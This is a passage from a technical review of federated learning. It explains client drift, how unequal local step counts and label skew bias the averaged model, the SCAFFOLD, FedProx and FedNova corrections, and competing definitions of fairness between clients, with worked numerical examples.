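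If all clients have the same curvature and take the same number of steps, the factor 1 − (1 − ηa_k)^t is the same for all of them and FedAvg converges to the true minimum. The nine similar clients and the odd tenth one met both conditions, so client drift did not contribute to the tenth client's loss of 0.81.

### The double penalty on small clients

Clients rarely take the same number of local steps, because client k takes t_k = E n_k/B steps, which grows with the size of its dataset, n_k. When the learning rate η is low, 1 − (1 − ηa_k)^t_k is roughly ηa_k t_k, so FedAvg behaves as if client k's loss had the weight p_k t_k. Both p_k and t_k are proportional to n_k, so the effective weight is proportional to n_k².

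For two clients with 100 and 900 examples, the small client's nominal weight is 10%, but its effective weight is 100²/(100² + 900²), or about 1.2%. The model in the earlier one-parameter example, which has two clients of these sizes, therefore settles near 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that FedAvg in general converges to a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of this reweighted objective. They also prove that the resulting error persists however low the learning rate η is, unlike the bias from unequal curvature, which disappears as η falls. A higher learning rate can even reduce the penalty for clients that take fewer steps. With one epoch and B = 10, the two clients take 10 and 90 steps. For losses of (w − c)², the small client's effective weight is 2.4% at η = 0.01 but 9.0% at η = 0.1, because at the higher rate both clients nearly reach their own optima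 in every round and the large client's extra steps have little effect.

Real datasets can be at least this uneven. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) uses FedISIC, a collection of skin images whose five clients hold between 814 and 12,413 images each. The n_k² rule would cut the smallest client's weight from 3.6% to about 0.35% and raise the largest client's from 54% to 83%.

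By the same rule, if the server weights all clients equally but they still train for the same number of epochs, the effective weight is proportional to n_k. The client with 100 examples is back at 10%, as in the size-weighted objective. This probably explains why equal weights did little for Helsinki in the seizure study until every client also trained on the same number of examples per round. Helsinki's accuracy fell again when that number rose, but unequal effective weights can't be the reason, since all clients still did the same amount of work. Drift is a more likely cause.

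Device speed, as well as dataset size, can cause clients to take different numbers of local steps. If the server gives clients a fixed time for each round, a fast phone completes more steps than a slow one and has more influence over the model, even if both hold the same amount of data.

### What label skew does inside a classifier

A neural network for classification has a final layer, often called the classifier, which turns a list of features h into one score per class. The score for class j is v_j · h, where v_j is that class's weight vector. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities q_j that add up to 1. For an example of class y, one step of SGD on the cross-entropy loss changes the weight vectors as follows:

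- v_y increases by η(1 − q_y)h
- v_j decreases by ηq_j h for every other class j

A client with only cat and dog images has no examples that raise the model's score for ships. Training on each of its images slightly lowers the ship score for inputs with similar features, and because the network uses many of the same features for all classes, the score also falls on images of ships. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* proves a related result for classes with few examples on a client. When the examples of a common class sufficiently outnumber those of a rare one, the combined update is likely to lower the rare class's score on its own examples.

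The same paper measures the effect on CIFAR-10 with five clients after 400 rounds. Before local training, all five have the shared model and therefore the same accuracy. After local training, a client's model does better than the shared model on classes that are common in its data and much worse on rare ones. Its accuracy on classes missing from its data is almost zero. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) describes this as forgetting and links it to unstable training of the shared model.

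Averaging restores some of what the clients forget. If one client in ten has examples of ships, its updates raise the predicted probability of a ship, while the other nine clients' updates lower it. As that probability falls, the downward changes shrink and the upward ones grow, so the class does not disappear completely. But the two need not balance at the probability that training on the pooled data would give.

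Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, tested how much of the damage is in the final layer. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, compared each layer's outputs across the clients' local models, and found that the final layer's differed most. They then froze the rest of the averaged network and retrained only its final layer on the pooled training data. At α = 0.1, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.7%, so the averaged model had learned useful features but its final layer used them poorly. Retraining on even a fiftieth of the data clearly improved accuracy. Because pooling images defeats the purpose of federated learning, they used this retraining only as a diagnostic and built a practical method on summary statistics of the features. A simpler method, penalising changes to the final layer during local training, raised accuracy by at most half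 a percentage point.

This matters for fairness because the suppression harms clients other than the ones that cause it. When the model gets worse at recognizing ships, only the few clients that have ships are affected. In FedISIC, the client with 814 images has only three of the eight classes, and one class makes up 94% of the second-largest client's images. When these clients train, they lower the model's scores for classes that matter to patients elsewhere.

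*OvA-LP* (2025) also identifies softmax as a cause, because it ties the scores of all classes together, and argues that changes to the server's averaging can reduce the effects but not remove the cause. This seems right for the final layer, but it goes too far as a general claim, because unequal step counts distort the weights even without softmax, and the server can correct that distortion.

### Accuracy under extreme label skew

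In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of the damage from label skew. They split each dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings of ten spoken words) equally among ten clients. In one version each client had a single class, and in another it had two. They compared FedAvg with central SGD that used batches ten times as large, to match the ten clients' combined batch.

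On IID data, FedAvg and central training performed almost equally well. With two classes per client and small batches, FedAvg lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, 15.6 on CIFAR-10 and 15.1 on the spoken-word data. With one class per client, it lost 11.3, 51.3 and 54.5 points. In another test, clients with skewed CIFAR-10 data used FedAvg to continue training a network that had already been trained centrally, and its accuracy fell. This is strong evidence of drift, because a slow start cannot explain why a good model gets worse.

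To explain the losses, Zhao and colleagues measured weight divergence, which is the distance between FedAvg's parameters and those of central SGD from the same starting point, divided by the size of the SGD parameters:

‖w_FedAvg − w_SGD‖ / ‖w_SGD‖

They proved an upper limit on the distance in the numerator. It has one term for the distance left over from earlier rounds, which can grow with further training, and one for the distance that each new round adds. The second term depends on the learning rate, the number of local steps, the size of the gradients and how far each client's class mix is from the overall mix. They measured this gap by summing the absolute differences in class shares, Σ_y |P_k(y) − P(y)|, and called it the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, it is 0 for a client with the overall mix and 1.8 for a client with one class.

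They then built clients at eight values of this distance, with five class mixes per value, and trained for 500 rounds with larger batches.

| Distance from the overall class mix | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.72 | 98.5% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.08 | 98.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 98.0% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 96.2% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
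| 1.8 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

Weight divergence after the first round also increased with the distance. But most of the loss in accuracy comes at the largest distances. If one class dominates a client's data and the others share the rest equally, a distance of 1.62 means 91% of the client's images are of that class, and 1.764 means 98%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 12 points as the dominant class's share rises to 91%, and by another 25 points as it rises from 91% to 100%.

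The theory fits these results only loosely. It gives an upper limit, which real training may not come near. It also suggests that more local steps should do more harm, but five local epochs were no worse than one. One epoch was already 50 steps on CIFAR-10 with the larger batches, so most of the harm may have happened by then. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on common test sets and did not report which classes or clients lost most.

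One remedy is to give all clients a small shared dataset with examples of every class. In one study, sharing an amount equal to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data raised accuracy by about 30 points. This works where suitable public data exist, and such data are much easier to obtain for animal photographs than for patient records.

### What SCAFFOLD, FedProx and FedNova correct

SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, corrects the direction of each local step. Client k stores an estimate g_k of its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these estimates, g. A local step is then

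w ← w − η(∇F_k(w) − g_k + g)

The correction removes the part of the gradient specific to the client and adds the part that all clients share. At the minimum of the average loss, g is zero and g_k equals the client's own gradient, so the corrected gradient is zero and local training leaves the model unchanged. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) uses this property to define the ideal correction. In the example with clients A and B, SCAFFOLD settles at 0.91 even with 20 local steps. Clients have to send twice as much data and store g_k between rounds, so the method suits five hospitals better than a million phones that may each take part once.

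Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, take a simpler approach with FedProx, which limits how far a client can drift. Instead of F_k(w), the client minimises

F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_server‖²

where w_server is the model it received and μ sets the strength of the penalty. FedProx reduces the bias without removing it. For clients A and B, the model settles at 0.67 with μ = 1 and at 0.85 with μ = 10, but with μ = 10 each round closes only 30% of the remaining distance. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which a standard FedAvg system would drop.

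FedNova, from Wang, Liu and colleagues, corrects for unequal numbers of steps. The server divides each client's update by the number of steps the client took, averages the results with weights p_k, and multiplies by the average number of steps. The client with 100 examples then has its nominal 10% weight again. On CIFAR-10, with 16 clients taking between 16 and 408 steps per round, this change alone raised pooled accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%. When all clients take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so it would leave clients A and B at 0.61.

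All three methods are meant to bring the model closer to the minimum of the average loss, which has its own bias against small or unusual clients. At that minimum, 0.91, client A's loss is 0.41 and client B's is 0.04. With seven local steps, uncorrected FedAvg would settle at 0.77, where the losses are 0.29 and 0.27. This is almost exactly the minimax choice, and SCAFFOLD would move the model away from it. The losses are nearly equal only because of the number of steps, and with 20 steps client B does much worse than either client does at 0.91. Removing drift can therefore raise the largest client loss as well as lower it.

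Drift correction and fairness are separate problems, but some methods address both. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) proposes DRDM, an algorithm that reduces drift while training for the least favourable mixture of clients. It compares DRDM with SCAFF-PD, which adds SCAFFOLD's drift correction to the same kind of objective.

### How much drift matters in practice

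Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments suggest that the harm from drift depends heavily on how extreme the skew is. They divided EMNIST, a larger dataset of handwritten characters, among 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. In one version they sorted all the data by label, and in another they gave each client a random 10% of its data and sorted the rest. The table gives the number of rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

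| Local epochs per round | FedAvg, all data sorted | SCAFFOLD, all data sorted | FedAvg, 10% random | SCAFFOLD, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

When the data is fully sorted, extra local work slows FedAvg down, and with five or more local epochs it needs more rounds than the 317 of the one-step baseline. When a tenth of the data is distributed at random, extra local work speeds FedAvg up, and it needs only a small fraction of the baseline's 365 rounds. SCAFFOLD is still faster, but by much less. Accuracy follows a similar pattern in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with most of the loss occurring when the data is most skewed.

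Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that the usual theory is too pessimistic for many real tasks. That theory measures how much the clients' gradients differ from their average, but large differences do no harm if the clients' resulting changes to the model cancel when the server averages them. Wang, Das and colleagues therefore propose a more direct measure, the average drift at optimum, which is the average change after every client trains locally from the minimum of the average loss. If the changes cancel, FedAvg stays at the minimum. The changes from clients A and B don't cancel, since 20 local steps from the minimum at 0.91 take them to 0.33 and 1.00, which average to 0.66.

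In both FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, and a next-word prediction dataset of posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, each client is a real person. On both datasets, the average drift stayed close to zero as the number of local steps increased. At some points during training on FEMNIST, the older theory's limit on drift was about ten times the actual value. This would explain why SCAFFOLD, despite its theoretical advantage, performs about as well as FedAvg on many realistic datasets.

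Wang, Das and colleagues' result is good evidence against assuming that drift is always the problem, but it covers label skew less well. They prove that drift vanishes in a linear regression with many clients, where every client has the same relationship P(y | x) between inputs and labels. Chen and colleagues showed that label skew breaks this condition when classes overlap. Wang, Das and colleagues also accept that the pessimistic theory matches results on artificially divided data, and suggest that where average drift is very large, personalized models may work better than more elaborate optimisation. Their measure of drift is an average over clients, so it can be zero while individual clients, including the badly served ones, drift far in opposite directions.

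Experiments on artificial splits still show large effects. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) compares six degrees of label skew. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and speed get steadily worse as the skew increases, while on MNIST they change little until each client has only one class. In *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026), five label-skewed clients train a network to recognise three-dimensional shapes. FedNova reaches 76.3% after 20 rounds, against 92.3% for central training, and only 50.8% against 100% on a clinical dataset. Slow progress may account for part of these gaps, since 20 rounds is not many, but correcting for the number of steps clearly does not solve label skew.

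### Which clients take part

The weights so far assume that every client is equally likely to take part in a round, but phones differ in how often they are available. A phone usually joins only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so someone who charges their phone in the car and relies on mobile data may hardly ever contribute. If client k takes part in a fraction r_k of rounds, its effective weight is very roughly proportional to r_k p_k t_k, or to r_k n_k² when clients train for equal numbers of epochs. If the client with 900 examples is always available and the one with 100 joins a third of the rounds, the small client's effective weight falls from 1.2% to about 0.4%.

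*FedeRage* (2026) illustrates the problem using five clients, three that take part with a probability of 0.3 and two with a probability of 0.05. FedAvg overfits to the frequent participants and is less accurate for the other two. If all five had equal nominal weights, each rare participant would have about 5% of the influence instead of 20%. The server could compensate by giving rare participants more weight when they do appear, but it usually doesn't know their probabilities, and reweighting can't help a client that never appears.

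Even perfectly random selection causes some instability, because the mix of classes among the chosen clients changes from round to round. *FedEve* (2025) calls this period drift and distinguishes it from client drift. Period drift pulls the model towards different classes in different rounds, but over many rounds it doesn't favour any particular clients, whereas uneven availability consistently favours the same ones.

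Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, measured the effect of availability in simulations based on recorded user behaviour from an app in three countries. They ran about 5,000 experiments on five standard tasks. In the baseline, every phone was always available and finished on time. In another scenario, the phones were equally fast but available only when the recorded users' phones had been.

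Among the runs that converged, uneven availability alone reduced average accuracy by a factor of 1.1 to 3.9. It also reduced fairness, measured by Jain's index, by a factor of 1 (no change) to 2.2. The index is 1 when all N clients have the same accuracy and 1/N when only one client has nonzero accuracy. The damage was greatest on tasks with few clients or few examples per client.

The upper ends of these ranges come from unfavourable settings. When phones differed in both availability and speed, half of the experiments still reached at least 88% of the baseline accuracy. Jain's index also depends on the spread of accuracies relative to their mean, so it falls when everyone's accuracy drops by the same number of points. Part of the measured unfairness is therefore lower overall accuracy. The index doesn't show which clients lost accuracy, or whether they were the rarely available ones.

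Slow phones may also join a round and then miss its deadline. In the same simulations, differences in speed generally hurt average accuracy more than differences in availability did, but availability did more harm to fairness. Extra local epochs made results much worse, because slow phones could no longer finish in time and the server abandoned rounds with too few replies. Many of these runs diverged. A longer deadline helped up to a point but slowed training.

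Li, Sahu and colleagues warn that dropping slow devices can bias the sample if the data on those devices differ from everyone else's. FedProx keeps slow devices by accepting whatever work they finish. But a phone that completes 10 steps while others complete 90 still has less influence than its nominal weight, unless the server corrects for the number of steps, as FedNova does.

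## Definitions of fairness between clients

Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness between clients, which can favour different models even when applied to the same losses. In *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, Carey and Wu (2025) criticise most papers for choosing a definition with little justification.

Papers also use the same term differently. Carey and Wu use "client-level fairness" for how a model's performance is distributed across clients. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey by Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), uses it for equal access to the training process. It is therefore safer to compare definitions by what they measure than by their names.

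### Four clients and three models

Suppose four clients have each trained a model alone, and the server can offer them one of three shared models. The table gives each client's loss on new data from its own distribution.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
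| Model C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

Model A halves the losses of clients 1 and 2 but leaves clients 3 and 4 worse off than if they had trained alone. Model B helps client 4 and doubles the losses of clients 1 and 2. Model C helps every client slightly.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.495 | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Standard deviation of losses | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Largest loss | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
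| Clients worse off than alone | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of loss gaps | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Model A has the lowest average loss, so it is the best under FedAvg's objective (here with equal client weights). Model B has the most uniform losses and the lowest maximum loss. Model C is the only one that gives every client a lower loss than the client would get by training alone. It also has the most equal loss gaps, where a client's loss gap is the shared model's loss on that client minus the loss of the client's local-only model.

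### Equal losses and the worst-served client

The most common definition requires uniform performance across clients. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) defines this as ε-loss parity, which holds if the variance of the client losses F_k(w) is at most ε. Other researchers measure uniformity by the standard deviation of the clients' accuracies. Of the 18 earlier methods that Carey and Wu classify, 11 are designed to make performance uniform.

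The main objection is that a model can become more uniform just by getting worse. A model that gave all four clients a loss of 0.98 would be perfectly uniform, but no client would have a lower loss than under A, and three would have a much higher one. Erraji and colleagues point out that under exact parity, every client's loss must be at least the lowest loss that the hardest client can reach. If no model can bring client 4 below 0.80, exact parity means a loss of 0.80 or more for every client.

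The minimax objective avoids part of this problem. It selects the model w that minimises max_k F_k(w), so making the better-served clients worse off never improves the result. But it doesn't protect those clients either, since by this measure model B is no better than a model that gives all four clients 0.80. Carey and Wu connect minimax training with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

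With thousands of clients, researchers often report the average accuracy of the worst 10% instead of the worst client's accuracy, but this can still be largely noise when each client has little test data. If every Twitter account in Li, Sanjabi and colleagues' data had five test tweets and the model's true accuracy were 65% on each account, the measured accuracy of the worst tenth would still average about 28% by chance. The standard deviation of accuracy across clients can be largely noise for the same reason.

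A client's loss may also be high because of its data. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three clients, one of which has data so noisy that no model predicts them well. For illustration, one model might give losses of 0.001, 0.001 and 1.0, and another 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9. The second model has a lower maximum and average loss, but it multiplies the first two clients' losses by ten to reduce the third client's loss by a tenth, which Ray Chaudhury and colleagues consider unfair.

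The example is persuasive only if fairness depends on ratios of losses. In absolute terms, the first two clients' losses rise by 0.009 each, and the third's falls by 0.1. But the general worry about noisy clients is sound, and it applies to client 4. If its labels are mostly noise, model B doubles the losses of two clients for a small gain on data that no model can predict well. If it just has few examples, model B may give it help it couldn't get elsewhere. The minimax objective treats both cases the same way.

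### Comparison with training alone

A federation is individually rational if no client has a higher loss with the shared model than with its local-only model. Only model C meets this condition. The condition makes sense as a minimum requirement because a client that does better alone has no reason to use the shared model. However, it does not rank the models that meet it.

This condition also guarantees the least to clients with little data, which most need help. Client 4's local-only model is poor, so any shared model with a loss of 0.95 or less satisfies the condition for that client, although B shows that 0.80 is possible. A client with only a handful of examples may have a local-only model that does no better than guessing, and then almost any shared model would satisfy the condition.

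Requiring equal loss gaps also means requiring clients to benefit equally from the shared model. Erraji and colleagues define a model as satisfying ε-loss gap parity if the variance of the gaps r_k(w) = F_k(w) − L_k* is at most ε, where L_k* is the best loss that client k could achieve with only its own data. Under model C, the gaps are −0.02, −0.02, −0.05 and −0.02. A negative gap means that the client does better with the shared model than alone. When L_k* is the same for every client, equal gaps and equal losses are the same requirement, because subtracting a constant from every loss doesn't change the variance.

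This definition allows clients with easy data to keep lower losses than clients with hard data, but a model can still satisfy it by making every client worse off. Suppose a fourth model gave losses of 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 and 1.15. Every gap would be 0.20, so the model would be perfectly fair by this definition and worse than training alone for every client. Erraji and colleagues saw this with their own method, which adds a penalty for unequal gaps to the training objective. On a dataset of clean and ambiguous digits, FedAvg gave every client a negative gap. With the strongest penalty, the gaps were far more equal, but they ranged from about +0.25 to +0.43, so every client did worse than it would have alone. Equal gaps are a reasonable aim only if the model must also be individually rational, or if overall performance counts too.

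The variance also penalises gains that harm no other client. If model C reduced client 3's loss from 0.55 to 0.30 without affecting the others, its gaps would become less equal. Erraji and colleagues estimate the local-only losses by training a model on part of each client's data and testing it on the rest, which works badly for clients with few examples.

All these measures use a client's performance on its own data, which may not reflect its reason for joining. Erraji and colleagues note that a hospital may want a model that can recognise cases the hospital rarely sees. Under label skew, the hospital's own test set contains few such cases, so a model that handles them well barely improves its measured performance.

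### Equal excess risk

A client's excess risk is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on its distribution. The baseline is therefore the best possible model instead of the one that the client could train with its own data. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *FOCUS*, use this quantity in a definition they call fairness via agent-awareness, "agent" being their word for a client. They measure unfairness as the largest difference in excess risk between any two clients:

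max over i, j of |E_i − E_j|, where E_k = F_k(w) − min over w′ of F_k(w′)

Smaller values are fairer. In principle, this handles noisy labels well. A client with random labels has a high loss under every model, but its excess risk can be low, so the model does not have to perform worse on other clients to reduce that loss. The result can be very different from minimax. In Mohri and colleagues' example, where one client's labels were coin tosses, the minimax model predicted label 1 with probability 0.5 and the averaged model with probability 0.75. The clients' excess risks are equal when that probability is 0.8, which is further from the minimax value than the average is.

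In a real federation, however, nobody knows the lowest reachable loss. The four clients' losses only give upper bounds of 0.15 for clients 1 and 2, 0.55 for client 3 and 0.80 for client 4, since at least one model achieves each of these losses. The table gives the largest difference in excess risk under three assumptions that fit these bounds.

| Assumed lowest losses of clients 1 to 4 | A | B | C |
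|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 0, 0, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Model C is the fairest in the first row, B in the second and A in the third. In the second row, client 4 has learnable data but too few examples, so most of its loss of 0.93 or 0.98 is avoidable. In the first and third rows, most of its loss is unavoidable.

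Chu and colleagues estimate the lowest loss using a model trained centrally on the data of all clients from the same group. They could do this because they had created the groups themselves, for example by rotating some clients' images. A server in a real federation would have neither the groups nor the pooled data.

Equal excess risks can also come from poor performance. On rotated MNIST digits, Chu and colleagues compared FedAvg with q-FFL, which gives more weight to clients with high losses. At its strongest setting, q-FFL reduced the largest difference in excess risk from 0.363 to 0.253, which is fairer by this definition. But average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 68.5%, and the worst-served client's loss doubled.

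### Error in proportion to data

The definitions so far ignore what each client contributes. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, consider the view that a client with more data should get a lower error. A federation is α-proportionally fair if, for every pair of clients with n_i ≤ n_j,

err_i ≤ α × (n_j/n_i) × err_j

With α = 1, a client with half as much data as another may have at most twice the other's error. A value below 1 favours small clients, and a value above 1 means some small client has a higher error than proportionality allows.

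Suppose the four clients hold 600, 600, 300 and 200 examples. Under proportionality, client 3 would then have twice client 1's loss, and client 4 would have three times client 1's loss. The actual multiples are 4.7 and 6.5 under model A, 1.2 and 1.3 under B, and 2.0 and 3.3 under C. Model C comes closest, mainly because its losses differ little from the local-only losses, which were already close to proportional.

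Whether this is fair depends on why a client has little data. Carey and Wu, extending an earlier example of Donahue and Kleinberg's, imagine a network of three hospitals that want to classify brain tumours from scans:

- If one hospital is rural and sees few patients, the other two may join mainly to help it, as Rawls's principle recommends.
- If one hospital can't afford good scanners, the network may want the model to perform equally well everywhere.
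- If one hospital had the money but chose not to spend it on good scans, the network may want to reward the other two with better performance.
- If all three made the same effort but see different types of tumour, the network may want the highest overall accuracy.

These cases are useful because they link each definition to a reason. But the server has only the number of examples, which is often not enough to tell whether a client was poor, unlucky or careless. The number is also a crude measure of contribution, because under label skew, 50 images of a rare tumour may improve the model more than 5,000 images of a common one.

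Rewarding clients for their contributions conflicts with treating them equally. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes how full equality weakens the incentive for well-resourced clients to contribute, while steep rewards increase inequality and discourage the others. A related concern is that clients with a lot of data will leave if equalising performance makes the model worse for them. In *Does Egalitarian Fairness Lead to Instability?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that equalising performance does not inevitably break up a federation. How much equality a stable federation can achieve depends on how unequal the datasets are.

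### Small and large clients in theory

To find out how clients of different sizes fare under averaging, Donahue and Kleinberg use a deliberately simple model from their earlier paper, *Model-sharing Games* (2020). Each client j wants to estimate its own true mean, such as a hospital's average recovery time, from n_j noisy samples. The average noise variance of a sample is μ_e, and the true means vary between clients with variance σ². A client that works alone has an expected squared error of μ_e/n_j. If the clients average their estimates, weighted by size, client j's expected error is

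err_j = μ_e/N + σ² × [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (N − n_j)²] / N²

where N is the total number of samples. The first term is the effect of noise, which shrinks as more clients join. The second is the cost of mixing in data from clients with different means, and it is highest for the clients with the smallest share of the data. In any federation of this kind, a smaller client therefore has a higher expected error than a larger one.

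With μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1, three clients get the following errors.

| Samples held | Errors when each works alone | Errors when all three average |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2.00, 2.00, 0.40 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

For clients of equal size, averaging helps if each has fewer than μ_e/σ² samples, which is 10 here. Clients with more samples already have good estimates, so averaging hurts them more than it helps. In the middle row, the large client would do slightly better alone, and the two small clients would do best as a pair, with an error of 1.50 each.

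Donahue and Kleinberg prove a limit on how far the errors can diverge. If no client has more than c × μ_e/σ² samples, then no client's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. The worst case is a federation of one large client and one tiny one. The large client learns almost alone, so its error is about μ_e/n_l, where n_l is its number of samples. The tiny client ends up with nearly the same estimate, but its true mean is different, which adds 2σ² to its expected error. The ratio of the two errors is then

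(μ_e/n_l + 2σ²) / (μ_e/n_l) = 1 + 2σ²n_l/μ_e

which equals 2c + 1 when n_l has its maximum value. The bound is tight, meaning that real cases can come arbitrarily close to it. It is not very reassuring, because it grows with the size of the largest client. With c = 10, a small client's error could be nearly 21 times as high as a large one's.

The next table shows what happens to a client with 6 samples when it joins a larger one.

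| Large client's samples | Small client's error | Large client's error | Ratio of errors | Bound | Proportional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 3.19 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 5.00 | 7 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 6.89 | 9 | 6.67 |

The small client does better than proportionality suggests when its partner has 20 samples and worse when its partner has 40. In the latter case, both clients would do better alone, with errors of 1.67 and 0.250. This is no coincidence. For two clients of different sizes n_s and n_l, the formula gives the same threshold for all three comparisons: the small client does worse than proportional, the small client loses by joining, and the large client loses by joining, exactly when

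2n_s n_l/(n_s + n_l) > μ_e/σ²

For larger federations, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if the arrangement is individually rational, no smaller client does worse than proportional. The reverse does not hold. In the federation with 5, 5 and 25 samples, the small clients do better than proportional, but the large one would prefer to leave.

A federation that treats small clients worse than proportionally should not last if clients can leave freely, but it can last indefinitely if a hospital group orders its members to take part or phones join by default. Small clients are also treated at least as well as proportionally if each client gets its own optimally weighted average, but then the clients don't share one model.

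The theory averages errors over random draws of the clients' true means, so before the draw, clients differ only in size. A client whose mean is far from everyone else's can do much worse than the formula predicts for its size. The error also measures distance from the client's true mean and goes to zero with enough data, like excess risk. Ordinary losses include noise that no amount of data removes, so there is less reason to expect them to be proportional. The results carry over to linear regression when clients have many more samples than the model has parameters, but Donahue and Kleinberg do not prove them for neural networks.

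### Core stability

Clients can also leave in groups. In game theory, an arrangement is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by forming its own coalition. Donahue and Kleinberg use this strict version. Under it, the federation of clients holding 5, 5 and 25 samples is unstable because the two small clients prefer to pair up.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues use a weaker version for a single shared model. They turn losses into utilities, u_k(w) = M − F_k(w), where M is a constant above the worst possible loss. With K clients, a model w is core-stable if there is no other model w′ and no group S of clients for which

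(|S|/K) × u_k(w′) ≥ u_k(w) for every client k in S

with strict inequality for at least one of them. A pair among four clients thus has a valid objection only if some other model at least doubles the utility of both, and a single client only if another model at least quadruples its utility. The alternative can be any model, including one that the group could not train from its own data.

When the group is all the clients, this definition guarantees that no other model can help one client without hurting another, and when the group is a single client, it guarantees that client at least 1/K of its best possible utility. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues call the second property proportionality, though the 1/K share does not depend on how much data a client holds.

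Their main theorem is that a core-stable model exists if the set of possible models is closed, bounded and convex, and two other conditions hold. First, each client's utility is a continuous function of the model's parameters. Second, for any positive weights on the clients, the models that maximise the weighted sum of utilities form a convex set, so any weighted average of two such models also maximises the sum.

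In the proof, each client has the weight 1/u_k(w), where w is the current model, and these weights determine which models maximise the weighted sum. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some model w* maximises the sum formed with its own weights, 1/u_k(w*). At w*, each of the K clients contributes exactly 1 to this sum, so the total is K, and no other model has a higher total. If a group S had a valid objection, each of its |S| members would contribute at least K/|S| under the alternative model, and at least one would contribute more. The total would then exceed K, which is impossible.

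Convex losses satisfy the second condition, so the theorem covers linear and logistic regression. In these cases, the model that maximises the product of the clients' utilities is core-stable. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses. For them, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove only a local guarantee, which rules out sufficiently large improvements within a certain distance of the trained model.

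Which of models A, B and C are stable depends on the constant M. With M = 1, client 4 has a utility of 0.02 under A and 0.20 under B, so it can object to A. Clients 1 and 2 each have a utility of 0.40 under B and 0.85 under A, so together they can object to B, and only C is stable. With M = 2, client 4's utilities under A and B are 1.02 and 1.20, no client's utility doubles under a different model, and all three models are stable. Multiplying a client's utilities by a constant never affects core stability, but adding a constant can.

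The same problem affects the example with one noisy client. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues write that the first two clients have reason to break away when their losses rise from 0.001 to 0.01. This is true if each client has its own M, just above its own worst loss. But with M = 1.01 for everyone, the two clients' utilities fall by less than 1%, and they have no valid objection. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues used one value of M for each dataset in their experiments.

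The core is not always robust to poor local data, although the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) lists such robustness as one of the core's attractions. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) constructs a counterexample in which all clients but one have identical preferences and the remaining one wants the opposite. With K clients, core stability guarantees the outlier 1/K of its best utility, and in this case the only way to provide that is to reduce every other client to about 1/K of its own best utility. If there are ten clients, nine of them lose about 90% of their best utility.

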